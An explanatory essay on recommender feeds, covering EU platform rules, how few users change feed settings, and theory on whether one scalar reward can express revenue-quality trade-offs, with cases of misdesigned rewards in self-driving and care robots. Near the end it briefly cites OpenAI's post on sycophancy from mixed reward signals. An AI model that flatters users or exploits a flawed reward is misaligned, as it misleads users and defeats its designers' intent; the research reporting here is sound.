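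The Commission has moved more slowly on user choice. Fabbri notes that by July 2026 it had issued no official interpretation of Article 27(3), and The Good Lobby, a campaign group, calls Article 38 "effectively dormant". The Commission has instead relied on the duty of very large platforms to assess and reduce serious risks. Lexology Pro's *TikTok to challenge "categorically false" DSA addictive design findings* (2026) reports that the Commission provisionally found TikTok's design addictive in February 2026, and that TikTok called the finding "categorically false". If the Commission confirms it, TikTok could face a fine of up to 6% of its annual turnover.

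The European Commission published a further provisional finding on 6 November, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*. When a user interacts more with one kind of video, TikTok recommends more of that kind, which the Commission considers harmful when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image. Here the law works more like a constraint than a user setting. It would protect people who never open the settings menu, including those whose viewing habits lead TikTok to show them more such videos.

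### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) regulates the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, because other businesses depend on them to reach customers. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) starts from the recommendation that an independent adviser would give, then lists fifteen other objectives that could lead a gatekeeper to recommend something else.

| Group | Objectives |
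|---|---|
| Immediate gains | Earning from other firms' sales; selling the platform's own products; extracting more from users; sponsored recommendations; creating advertising space; learning users' preferences |
| Future gains | Engagement and retention; shaping perceptions; steering demand for operational reasons; making users depend on the platform's other services; protecting the platform's position as gateway |
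| Influence, welfare and integrity | Persuasion for third parties; ideological and social influence; welfare and the public interest; integrity and safety |

"Revenue" in a simple two-objective model covers many motives. Some departures from independent advice, such as those made for safety, may also benefit users. Outsiders often cannot tell whether an item ranks highly because it is relevant, because someone paid or because the platform owns it.

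A formula in a companion paper shows what a ranking rule implies about whose interests count. In Franck and Peitz (2026), *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power*, each offer gets the score

*s* = *v* − *αp*,

where *v* is the estimated value of the offer to the user, *p* is its price and *α* sets how much the price matters. If the platform gives a weight of *λ* to the buyer's gain, *v* − *p*, and 1 − *λ* to the seller's profit, and all sellers have the same costs, then *α* = 2 − 1/*λ*. Full weight on buyers makes *α* equal to 1, and equal weights make it 0, so price has no effect on the order.

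Suppose offer A is worth €100 to a buyer and costs €80, while offer B is worth €90 and costs €60. The buyer gains €20 from A and €30 from B, but B ranks first only if *α* is above 0.5, which gives buyers more than two-thirds of the weight. A platform that weighs both sides equally ranks A first.

Article 6(5) of the DMA bars gatekeepers from ranking their own products and services above similar ones from other companies, and Article 13 bars them from getting around the rules through design. A gatekeeper that adds a bonus to the scores of its own products has to remove it, but the DMA does not set *α*, so the gatekeeper can still choose how much price counts for everyone. ICLE, a US research centre on law and economics, objects that the act's standards are too vague and leave the Commission to decide when a market is fair enough. Moving a decision from a company to a regulator therefore raises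 the same question of who can challenge it.

### How many people use the controls

Most people keep the feed they are given. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 study of active US users of X, who were recruited through a survey company; 4,965 completed it. Before the study began, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. Far fewer people use other controls. Chapman and Steinberg report figures for TikTok and Meta, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk* report on Snap and YouTube gives one for Snapchat's parental controls.

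| Control | Use |
|---|---|
| X's chronological feed, 2023 | 24% of study participants |
| TikTok's keyword filter, EU, March 2025 | 2,619,937 users |
| Screen-time and parental tools at TikTok and Meta | Often under 2% of minors |
| Snapchat's Family Center | 0.33% of teenage users |
| Liking a custom feed on Bluesky, January 2026 | At most 4% of 33.2 million accounts |

TikTok's figure represents less than about 6% of its monthly users in the EU, because a platform that counts as very large has at least 45 million of them. The Bluesky figure is an upper limit on how many people liked a feed, because the feeds had 1.32 million likes in total and one person can like several. It may still understate use, since people can read a feed without liking it. Of the 49,069 feeds with at least one like, 77% had ten or fewer and only 121 had more than 1,000.

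Defenders of user choice reply that platforms make the alternatives unattractive. Before the Dutch ruling, Meta hid the non-profiled feed behind a logo, and people who chose it lost direct access to their messages. Usage in the Netherlands could now show how many people switch when the option is easy to find and stays on. Fabbri doubts that better controls alone will turn passive users into active ones. Meta's staff correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional reminder to take a break.

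Users who switch feeds see different posts. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), which had people use each of X's feeds for a week, found less news in the algorithmic feed. Gauthier and colleagues, who randomly assigned people to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, also found fewer posts from traditional media in the algorithmic feed, along with more conservative content. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 82.1% of those moved to the algorithmic feed used X at least as much as before, compared with 76.8% of those who stayed. Moving people the other way lowered the figure by only 1.6 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The platform may therefore lose little activity when people opt out of the algorithmic feed, although participants were paid to stay on their assigned feed.

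### Effects on other people

A user's choice of feed can also have externalities, meaning effects on other people. In the X experiment, moving from the chronological to the algorithmic feed made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. It also made them 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president positively. Party loyalty did not change, but such opinions can influence votes and therefore elections, which affect everyone.

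Switching the algorithm off may not undo these effects. The researchers found no comparable change in opinion among people who moved from the algorithmic to the chronological feed. They attribute this to the algorithm leading people to follow conservative activists, whose posts then keep appearing in the chronological feed. Users who discover the setting after years on the platform have less control than users who are offered it at the start.

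Users' choices can also help or harm creators. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) found in a simulation that a chronological feed lowers engagement on average but spreads it more evenly among the accounts people already follow. This doesn't help newcomers whom nobody follows yet. X reserves places in its algorithmic feed for little-known authors, so each reader who leaves that feed reduces those authors' chance of finding an audience. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* warns that filtering out unwanted content could also increase polarisation.

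One answer is to let people choose within legal limits, so that they can pick a feed but a platform cannot offer one that endangers children. Another is to let communities choose instead of individuals. Both approaches leave the decision to people who do not earn money from the result, although the conflict between users and everyone else remains.

### Gaming a published rule

Publishing a ranking rule helps people choose a feed, but it also leads some people to write posts to suit the rule, as happened with X's weights. Some accounts on Bluesky add the ten most popular hashtags to every post to sell products. Feed creators respond by blocking accounts, filtering suspicious combinations of words or accepting posts only from an approved list. One creator said adding a new spammer to the filter takes a second. A platform can describe its main criteria, as Article 27 requires, without publishing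 every weight, but outsiders then have less to check.

Sellers' efforts to rank higher can also benefit users. If a shop with *α* = 1 publishes its formula, the seller of offer A can regain first place by cutting the price from €80 to just under €70. Franck and Peitz warn that studies of ranking rules can reach the wrong conclusion if they hold prices and other seller behaviour fixed. Once sellers adjust, a rule that appeared to harm welfare may improve it, or the reverse.

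## Can a single number express the trade-off?

Once someone has decided how to balance revenue and quality, an engineer has to turn that decision into something an agent can learn from, usually a single number. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of one scalar reward. If the hypothesis is true, separate objectives and limits may still be convenient, but they cannot express any goal that a well-chosen reward could not.

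### The dispute over *Reward is enough*

Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, later went further in *Reward is enough* (2021). They argue that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce intelligence, including perception, language and social skills. For example, a squirrel that only tries to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead rivals that might steal them. They discuss conflicting objectives only briefly, writing that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and attitudes that favour or avoid risk. They regard multi-objective learning as a special case, and expect solutions to the general problem to cover it.

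Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reverse that last argument. They argue that a single reward is a vector with one entry, so a method that handles several rewards also handles one, but the reverse does not hold. They accept that weights can combine objectives, but object that some good policies are not the best under any weights and that no single number can represent a strict priority. They add that an animal values food more when hungry and water more when thirsty, so the relative value of the two keeps changing.

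The argument from animals is weaker than the other two. Hamidi and Deacon (2025) point out in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that the state can include how hungry the animal is, and the reward for food can then depend on it. Having many drives therefore does not rule out a scalar reward. They think the difficulty comes from drives with lethal limits, such as body temperature, which an animal has to keep within bounds rather than maximise.

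The dispute is partly about what people should build. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that earns a reward for each round pebble it collects and ends up inventing technologies and founding a company to collect more. Vamplew and colleagues compare this scenario to a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity to make paperclips. They add that designers will usually find it easier to specify several rewards than one that captures everything. These may be good reasons to keep objectives separate even if a single number could in principle express them all.

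### A policy that no weights select

Suppose a company has three policies whose revenue and quality scores are (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). None dominates another. If quality has a weight of 1 and revenue a weight of *w*, their total scores are 10*w*, 4*w* + 4 and 10. The middle policy beats the high-revenue one only if *w* is below 0.67, and it beats the high-quality one only if *w* is above 1.5, so no weight ranks it first. With equal weights, the middle policy scores 8 and the other two score 10.

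Yet a reasonable person might want the middle policy. If the company's utility is revenue multiplied by quality, the three policies are worth 0, 16 and 0, but no choice of weights will lead to the policy worth 16.

A defender of weights can reply that the company should give half of its users the high-revenue feed and the other half the high-quality feed. The average outcome is then (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) on both objectives. But no user gets a feed with a quality of 5, because half of them get a feed with a quality of 0 and the rest get the high-quality feed, which earns nothing.

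The two sides are averaging at different points. One calculation averages the outcomes first and then applies the utility function *u*. The other applies *u* to each outcome and then averages. If *R* is the outcome and E stands for the average, the results are

utility of the average = *u*(E[*R*]) and average of the utility = E[*u*(*R*)].

*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the technical terms "scalarised expected return" for the utility of the average and "expected scalarised return" for the average of the utility. When utility is revenue multiplied by quality, these two measures rank the two plans in opposite orders.

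| Plan | Average outcome | Utility of the average | Average of the utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle policy for everyone | (4, 4) | 16 | 16 |
| Each extreme for half of the users | (5, 5) | 25 | 0 |

With a weighted sum, the two calculations always give the same result. Under equal weights, for example, the split plan scores 10 either way. A weighted sum therefore cannot show whether a platform treats its users alike or sacrifices half of them for the other half.

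*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) recommends the utility of the average when the trade-off over many episodes matters. Like a limit on an average, this criterion suits revenue better than quality, because each person sees only their own feed. A company could sensibly count total revenue but require a quality of at least 4 for every user, and would then choose the middle policy.

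The company also has to decide what counts as one outcome. If each user gets the high-revenue feed one day and the high-quality feed the next, everyone averages (5, 5) over a fortnight, but every day is still at one extreme. Whether that is acceptable depends on if a good day makes up for a bad one.

### Which rankings a reward can reproduce

The three policies show that weights on revenue and quality can fail. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that in one important sense a cleverer reward cannot succeed either. They consider Markov rewards, the standard kind, which depend only on the current state and action. They also require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best one. A reward that only identifies the best policy correctly may lead the agent to prefer the wrong one among those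 it finds.

Suppose the ranking depends on each policy's expected returns on *k* objectives. Their Theorem 1 states that if any scalar Markov reward reproduces this ranking, then so does a weighted sum of the original rewards:

*R*(*s*, *a*) = *w*₁*R*₁(*s*, *a*) + … + *w*ₖ*R*ₖ(*s*, *a*).

A new reward therefore cannot express any trade-off that a weighted sum of the original rewards cannot. The proof starts with a count of how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The policy's expected return is the sum of each count times the reward for that action in that state. For example, if a policy shows 3 advertisements and 7 videos by this count, its expected return is 3 times the reward for an advertisement plus 7 times the reward for a video. Two policies with equal returns on every objective must tie in the ranking, so the new reward must also give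 them equal returns. Only weighted sums of the original returns always do this.

Skalse and Abate compare this to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. He showed that if a group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. In the reinforcement learning version, the objectives take the place of the members.

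The theorem rules out several natural goals, and small examples show why.

A worst-case goal ranks policies by whichever objective is lowest. With outcomes written as (revenue, quality), it treats (4, 4), (4, 9) and (9, 4) as equal. A weighted sum can tie the first two only if quality has no weight, and it can tie (4, 4) with (9, 4) only if revenue has none. Tying all three therefore requires giving neither objective any weight, which makes every policy tie, so no weighted sum can reproduce the worst-case ranking.

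The company might instead want the most revenue possible with a quality of at least 9, and rank policies below that limit by quality. The (revenue, quality) outcomes (3, 9) and (3, 9.5) then tie because both meet the limit and earn the same, so a weighted sum must give quality no weight. But that sum would rank (5, 8) above (3, 9) for its higher revenue, even though (5, 8) violates the limit.

A weighted sum of quality and revenue cannot express a strict priority on quality, because any positive weight on revenue is too large for some pair of policies. With a weight of 1 on quality and 0.001 on revenue, an extra 6 units of revenue outweigh a quality difference of 0.005. With a smaller weight on revenue, the same problem occurs at smaller quality differences. With a weight of zero, revenue cannot break ties between policies of equal quality.

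Skalse and Abate also show that a single reward cannot express the goal of meeting as many targets as possible. The exceptions to their results are cases in which the goal has, in effect, only one objective. For example, one reward is enough for a worst-case goal if the same objective is always the lowest. One reward is also enough when no policy can meet a limit, because the agent can then only try to get closer to it.

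Skalse and Abate's second theorem concerns risk. Many people would take a guaranteed reward of 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists describe this caution with a utility function that flattens as the total grows, such as a logarithm. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of 0.5 or more, no Markov reward has a return equal to the logarithm of another Markov reward's return. If two Markov rewards rank every sequence of steps the same way, their returns can differ only by a scale factor and an added constant.

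### When the goal is a set of acceptable policies

People do not always have a complete ranking in mind and may only know which policies they would accept. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that Markov rewards cannot express all goals of this kind either. Singh and Precup co-wrote both this paper and *Reward is enough*.

In one of their examples, an agent has two states and two actions, and must take a different action in each state. Similarly, suppose a user opens a feed every morning and every evening, and the company wants to show exactly one advertisement a day, in either the morning or the evening. The state records the time of day but not what the user has already seen.

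No reward function separates the two acceptable policies from the two unacceptable ones. Each pair contains one morning with an advertisement and one without, and one evening with an advertisement and one without. If every day counts equally, the pairs therefore have the same total score, so the acceptable policies cannot both score higher than the unacceptable ones.

Such cases are common in small random problems. Abel and colleagues generated environments with a handful of states and actions and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly all settings, some sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or detects that none exists, but it requires a full description of the environment, which nobody has for a feed with millions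 of users.

Setting both a minimum and a maximum of one advertisement a day solves the advertisement problem. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that such limits work in general. Its version of the two-state example counts how often the agent takes one of the actions, with a discount factor of 0.9. Always taking that action gives a total of 10 and never taking it gives 0, so a minimum of 2 and a maximum of 8 rule out all but the two acceptable policies.

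More generally, Miura proves that several rewards with a limit on each can separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from the rest. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. The only condition is that policies with identical behaviour are judged the same way. The proof may need as many limits as there are unacceptable policies, so it doesn't show how to write a short list of rules for a feed.

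### The assumptions behind a single number

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, ask what people's preferences must be like for Sutton's hypothesis to hold. They start from preferences between histories, meaning sequences of what the agent observes and does, and between lotteries over histories. A scalar Markov reward can represent these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

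1. Completeness: the person can compare any two options, even if the answer is a tie.
2. Transitivity: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
3. Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate.
4. Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
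5. Temporal *γ*-indifference: if the same event comes before two histories, it multiplies the difference in their value by a factor that depends only on that event. What has already happened therefore cannot reverse a preference about what comes next.

The first four conditions come from the utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. They guarantee that a number can describe how good a whole history is. The fifth allows that number to be split into rewards for single steps, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues have also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check it.

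Goals with several objectives can violate any of the last three conditions. The daily advertisement example violates the fifth condition, because whether an evening advertisement is welcome depends on what happened that morning.

Bowling and colleagues show that limits violate independence and continuity, using an agent that chooses left (L) or right (R) twice. The agent should earn as much revenue as possible while keeping average quality at or above a minimum, and any plan that meets the minimum is better than any plan that does not. The payoffs below are illustrative.

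| History | Revenue | Quality relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 10 | −1 |
| LR | 4 | −1 |
| RL | 8 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | +1 |

Plan A is an even chance of RL or RR, and plan B is always LL. Plan A averages a revenue of 4 and exactly meets the minimum. Plan B earns 10 but falls short of the minimum, so A is better. If each plan is mixed half and half with RR, the mixture with A earns 2 and is 0.5 above the minimum, while the mixture with B earns 5 and exactly meets it. Both mixtures are allowed, so the one with B is better because it earns more. Mixing both plans with RR in the same proportion has reversed the preference, which violates independence.

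This ranking violates continuity. Plan C is an even chance of LR or RR. It meets the quality minimum, as plan A does, but earns only 2, so it ranks below A. LL ranks last because it falls below the minimum. Continuity requires some lottery between A and LL to be exactly as good as C. But A has no quality to spare, so even a one-in-a-million chance of LL takes the lottery below the minimum and makes it worse than C. Without that chance, the lottery is simply A, which is better than C.

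Bowling and colleagues conclude that constrained goals do not always fit their account of goals and purposes. That could be a reason to doubt either constrained goals or the account. Independence is persuasive for apples and chocolate because the chocolate a person might have won does not affect the value of the apple they did win. Under a limit on average quality, though, the outcome of one session affects what is acceptable in another. Sessions that end in RR exceed the required quality, so the company can reasonably accept lower quality in other sessions to earn more revenue.

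Taking the utility of the average outcome violates independence for the same reason. If utility is revenue multiplied by quality, (10, 0) and (0, 10) are both worth 0, so independence requires any lottery between them to be worth 0 as well. But an even lottery has an average outcome of (5, 5), which has a utility of 25. Averaging the utilities of the two outcomes gives 0, which satisfies the requirement.

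Strict priorities violate only the continuity condition. Melvin Hausner showed in the 1950s that preferences which meet the first three conditions still have a utility, but it may be a list of numbers compared entry by entry, as words in a dictionary are ordered letter by letter. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends this result to agents that act over many steps. Its "Safety First" condition describes an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes an option worse than every safe one. Two numbers are then enough, one for safety and one for everything else. In the paper's example, the agent gives up a high reward for a safer route, but takes the higher reward where both routes are equally safe.

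Few people would apply such a rule consistently to a feed. Any feed with posts has some chance of showing a harmful one, so the safest feed is empty. A company that shows any posts has accepted some risk in exchange for something else, which is the kind of trade that continuity describes.

### What scalar rewards can still do

Defenders of scalar reward can accept all of these theorems and still argue that engineers need good behaviour, not a perfect ranking of every policy.

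They are right about a single policy. Skalse and Abate themselves show that a Markov reward can make any one deterministic, stationary (unchanging over time) policy optimal. The reward is 0 for the action the policy takes in each state and −1 for any other action. If the middle policy (4, 4) meets these conditions, this reward selects it, even though no weights on revenue and quality do.

The recipe is of little use to someone who does not yet know the policy. It also ranks imperfect policies badly. Suppose one agent departs from the chosen policy 100 times to show a slightly weaker video, and another does so 50 times to show a scam. If the timing is similar, the agent that shows scams scores higher. Silver and colleagues likewise say that a reward can in principle encode any behaviour, but they treat this as a much weaker claim than their own.

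This recipe does not work for policies that must act at random. No Markov reward makes an even mix of rock, paper and scissors the only best policy, because always playing rock would score just as well. Limits cause the same problem. In the earlier example, a company that needed an average revenue of 6 had to mix policies B (5, 7.5) and C (8, 3.6). At a revenue weight of 1.3, B, C and every mixture of them score 14, so the right mixture is one of the best policies but not the only one.

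A weighted sum can imitate a strict priority more easily when there are only finitely many options. *VSPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training language models on accuracy and a second trait such as brevity, includes a formula for a large enough weight. In a feed that puts quality first, each lower-quality option has a ratio of the extra revenue it earns over the best-quality option to the quality it lacks, and the weight on quality must exceed the largest of these ratios. For a choice between (6, 9.00) and (0.5, 9.01), with revenue listed first, the weight must exceed 5.5/0.01, or 550.

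An environment with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, so some weight on quality is always large enough for all of them. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's result because they also rank policies that act at random. Mixtures of policies can differ arbitrarily little in quality and still differ widely in revenue, so no single weight is large enough for all mixtures.

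Very large weights also magnify errors. If predictions of quality are off by 0.05, a weight of 550 turns the error into 27.5 points, more than the whole revenue scale from 0 to 10. The ranking then mostly follows the errors. A true strict priority has the same weakness, so the problem is more with acting on tiny differences in quality than with using a large weight to imitate strict priority.

### Adding memory to the state

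The strongest reply is to give the agent a record of the rewards it has collected. Skalse and Abate describe an agent that can collect one unit of either of two rewards and whose goal is to keep the lower total as high as possible. Its best choice depends on how much of each it already has, which is also the difficulty with thresholds on a total return. Including the running totals in the state solves the problem.

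The reward for each step can then be the resulting increase in utility. If a session has two slots and utility is again revenue multiplied by quality, an advertisement in the first slot changes the totals from (0, 0) to (1, 0), so utility stays at 0 and the reward is 0. A good video in the second slot changes the totals to (1, 1), and the reward is 1. A second advertisement would have given a reward of 0. The rewards always add up to the utility of the whole session, so an ordinary agent that maximises their sum learns to provide some of each.

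Bowling and colleagues note that such a reward exists for any preferences that meet their first four conditions. It can also express caution about risk. In one of their examples, an agent receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1. An agent that dislikes variation enough should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1, but to do this it must remember the first result.

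Much of the dispute over whether scalar reward can represent risk-averse utilities is about whether the reward may depend on the past. Silver and colleagues write that scalar reward can represent them, and they define an environment whose output, including the reward, may depend on the entire history. Skalse and Abate prove that Markov rewards cannot, but the two claims are compatible because Markov rewards don't depend on earlier history.

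Memory makes learning harder because it multiplies the number of states. Suppose a session has up to 50 slots, each filled with an advertisement, a good video or a weaker video. The agent needs to track how many advertisements and good videos it has shown so far, and these two counts have 1,326 possible combinations, so each existing state could split into that many. Abel and colleagues leave out rewards based on history partly because the number of histories grows so quickly with their length. Bowling and colleagues note that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward at all.

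The agent may also need to keep receiving rewards after training, because it uses its reward totals so far to choose its next action. This is the main finding of *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*. A feed can record advertising revenue within seconds, but if it measures quality with a survey that most users never answer, the agent has no running total of quality to use.

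Memory fixes only failures of the fifth condition. With it, a scalar reward can express the daily advertisement goal and any goal that applies a utility function to each session. Memory cannot fix failures of independence or continuity, because those conditions concern whole histories, which already include everything that happened. Even with memory, no scalar reward ranks every policy correctly when the goal is a strict priority over infinitely many mixtures or a limit on the average across all users.

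### What this means for a designer

The reward hypothesis is true only for preferences that meet the five conditions, or the first four if the reward can depend on the past. Vamplew and colleagues are right that weighting the objectives misses some good policies and cannot fully express a strict priority. An agent trained on a single number may still behave well. Often some reward would lead to the right policy, but nobody can write it down without already knowing the policy.

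For a feed, the most useful step is to settle what the company averages over. If only platform-wide totals matter and the company may treat sessions differently, a weighted sum loses little. Mixing policies across sessions removes any inward curve in the front, and staff can choose the mixture directly. Pinterest's agents are close to this case, since they make millions of separate choices and their designers judge them by average results.

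If every user should get a decent feed, the average is the wrong target, and the system needs a record for each user, such as how many advertisements they have seen today, with a reward or limit that depends on it. Spotify's changing multiplier is a small example of such a record, kept for one playlist at a time. For a minimum across the whole platform, staff can use a limit instead of looking for a reward that may not exist.

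Absolute prohibitions do not need a number. X removes posts from blocked accounts before it computes any scores, so those posts stay out however many likes they are predicted to get. This works for anything the system can recognise in advance. When the system can only estimate the chance that a post is harmful, someone has to choose a cut-off, and lowering it removes more harmless posts along with the harmful ones.

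Training seldom finds the best policy, so an agent with a slightly lower total reward may come closer to what the company wanted. Staff can tell whether it does only if they also track revenue and the quality each user received.

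## Do weights that suit one system suit another?

A company that has found good weights for one feed may want to reuse them in another. On the curve *q* = 10 − *r*²/10, an agent that weights revenue and quality equally chooses a revenue of 5 and a quality of 7.5. Suppose the company has a second feed whose users mind advertising more, so that its curve is *q* = 10 − *r*²/2.5. The score is then *r* + 10 − *r*²/2.5, which peaks where its slope, 1 − 0.8*r*, is zero. With the same weights, the agent now chooses a revenue of 1.25, three-quarters lower than on the first feed, and a quality of 9.375.

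Whether this is a mistake depends on what the weights mean. If they represent what a unit of quality is worth to the company, the second feed should carry less advertising, because each advertisement lowers quality more there. But staff often adjust weights until the results look acceptable, and then the weights reflect only what produced a certain outcome on a certain curve. To get a quality of 7.5 on the second feed, staff would need a revenue weight of 2, which gives a revenue of 2.5. To get a revenue of 5, they would need a weight of 4, and quality would fall to 0. A minimum quality would instead protect users equally on both feeds, and the company would absorb the difference in revenue.

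Trade-off curves can differ even within one company. Pinterest had to set different rewards for different types of advertising campaign, and changing the same setting in its home feed had different effects for different groups of users.

### Scales, lasting harm and who pays

Weights also depend on the units of the rewards. If the first feed recorded revenue in units a tenth of the size, a revenue of 5 would become 50. With equal weights, the feed would then choose the most revenue possible and a quality of 0. Staff can correct this by dividing the revenue weight by ten.

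Differences in how much the rewards vary are harder to notice. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into computer programs, points out that a reward with a large spread can dominate a weighted sum even when the designer meant several rewards to matter. The spread can differ between products in the same shop. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective*, trained a model for the Chinese retailer JD.com to pick out and explain technical terms on product pages. Smartphones attracted many clicks and likes, while ceremonial items attracted almost none, even when the terms were good. The team had to correct for exposure before the same reward could work for both.

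Some harms also last longer than others. A feed that shows too many ads today can show fewer tomorrow, but a car cannot undo a collision. A weighted sum does not account for this difference, because enough minutes saved will make up for any finite penalty.

The people who bear the consequences differ too. A reader who dislikes a feed can close it, but a cyclist has no say in how a passing car balances speed against risk. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, list passengers, taxi companies, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians and nearby residents among those with a stake in how a car drives. They add that even the same car may need different weights in two regions, because values and driving habits vary.

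### What early driving rewards would have accepted

Knox and colleagues examined 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They studied ten in detail and could estimate total rewards for nine, which date from 2017 to 2020.

Their simplest test compared a car that stays parked with one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher score. A reward of 1 per kilometre with a penalty of 3 for a collision would have this flaw. On a 10-kilometre trip, the car that crashes halfway collects 5 − 3 = 2, while the parked car collects 0.

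A second test measured how much risk each reward would accept. It finds the probability *p* of a successful trip at which driving is exactly as good as staying parked:

*G*(parked) = *p* × *G*(success) + (1 − *p*) × *G*(crash),

where *G* is the total reward for a trip. Suppose a completed trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a trip that ends in a crash earns −90. Then *p* is 0.9, so the reward accepts one crash for every nine completed trips. If each trip is 10 kilometres and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 95 kilometres.

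Knox and colleagues compared the results with police-reported collisions in the United States. Even under the most cautious of the nine rewards, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver and still be acceptable. The crash rate for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, but a factor of 2,000 leaves a lot of room for error. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply.

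The low penalties had a practical purpose, since a car that cannot yet drive well may learn never to move if the penalty is heavy. As its driving improves, though, a low penalty becomes too small to prevent crashes that the car could now avoid. A weight can therefore stop suiting even the system engineers chose it for. Knox and colleagues suggest writing down the true penalty separately, starting training with a smaller one and raising it to the true value as the car improves.

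Thirteen of the 19 publications also rewarded a way of driving rather than a result, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. These rewards can speed up learning, but they fail when conditions change. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

### Tuning by trial and error

All eight driving teams that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their rewards by hand until the car drove acceptably. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested the effects of this practice in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. In their survey of 24 experts, 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function.

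Booth and colleagues tested agents in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many steps as possible without hunger, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty. A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They trained agents on 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents avoided hunger.

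They then changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked the functions again. When they lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07. For two different learning rates, it was 0.11. In a smaller comparison of four algorithms, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With the same task and the same definition of success, one reward function scored 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another.

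Thirty experts then had an hour each to design a reward for the same task. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest layout, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one standard algorithm. Of the experts' rewards, 83% worked when food and water were close together, but only 47% still worked when the two were in opposite corners.

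A common mistake was to rate how good each situation was without considering how rewards add up. One expert gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and negative rewards for the rest. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, which earns 0.3 at every step. These results come from a single toy problem, but there are many more ways to make the same mistake when designing rewards for a feed or a car.

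Knox and colleagues found no method for measuring how closely a reward matches what the people affected want. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) later proposed one, which compares a person's preferences between sets of outcomes with the preferences the reward implies. The measure can mislead if people's stated preferences do not reflect their real ones.

Language models now do some of the trial and error of designing rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes several reward functions, trains an agent on each and revises the best. In one run on a button-pressing task, the best of eight rewards led to success in 89% of attempts and the worst in none. The researchers then tested 30 possible improvements to these systems on nine tasks, and only four clearly helped. They conclude that choices based on intuition often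 fail to transfer to other tasks and methods.

Automation has not removed the risk of harm either. In a simulated care task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

### Several rewards in a chat assistant

Companies also train chat assistants on a mixture of rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a process in which the model writes responses to a prompt, each response is scored on several reward signals, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI notes that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape how the model behaves.

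A widely used training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write a group of responses to the same question. With several rewards, engineers usually add them into one total for each response. GRPO then computes

advantage = (total − group average) / group standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how spread out the totals are. A positive advantage makes a response more likely in future, and a negative one less likely.

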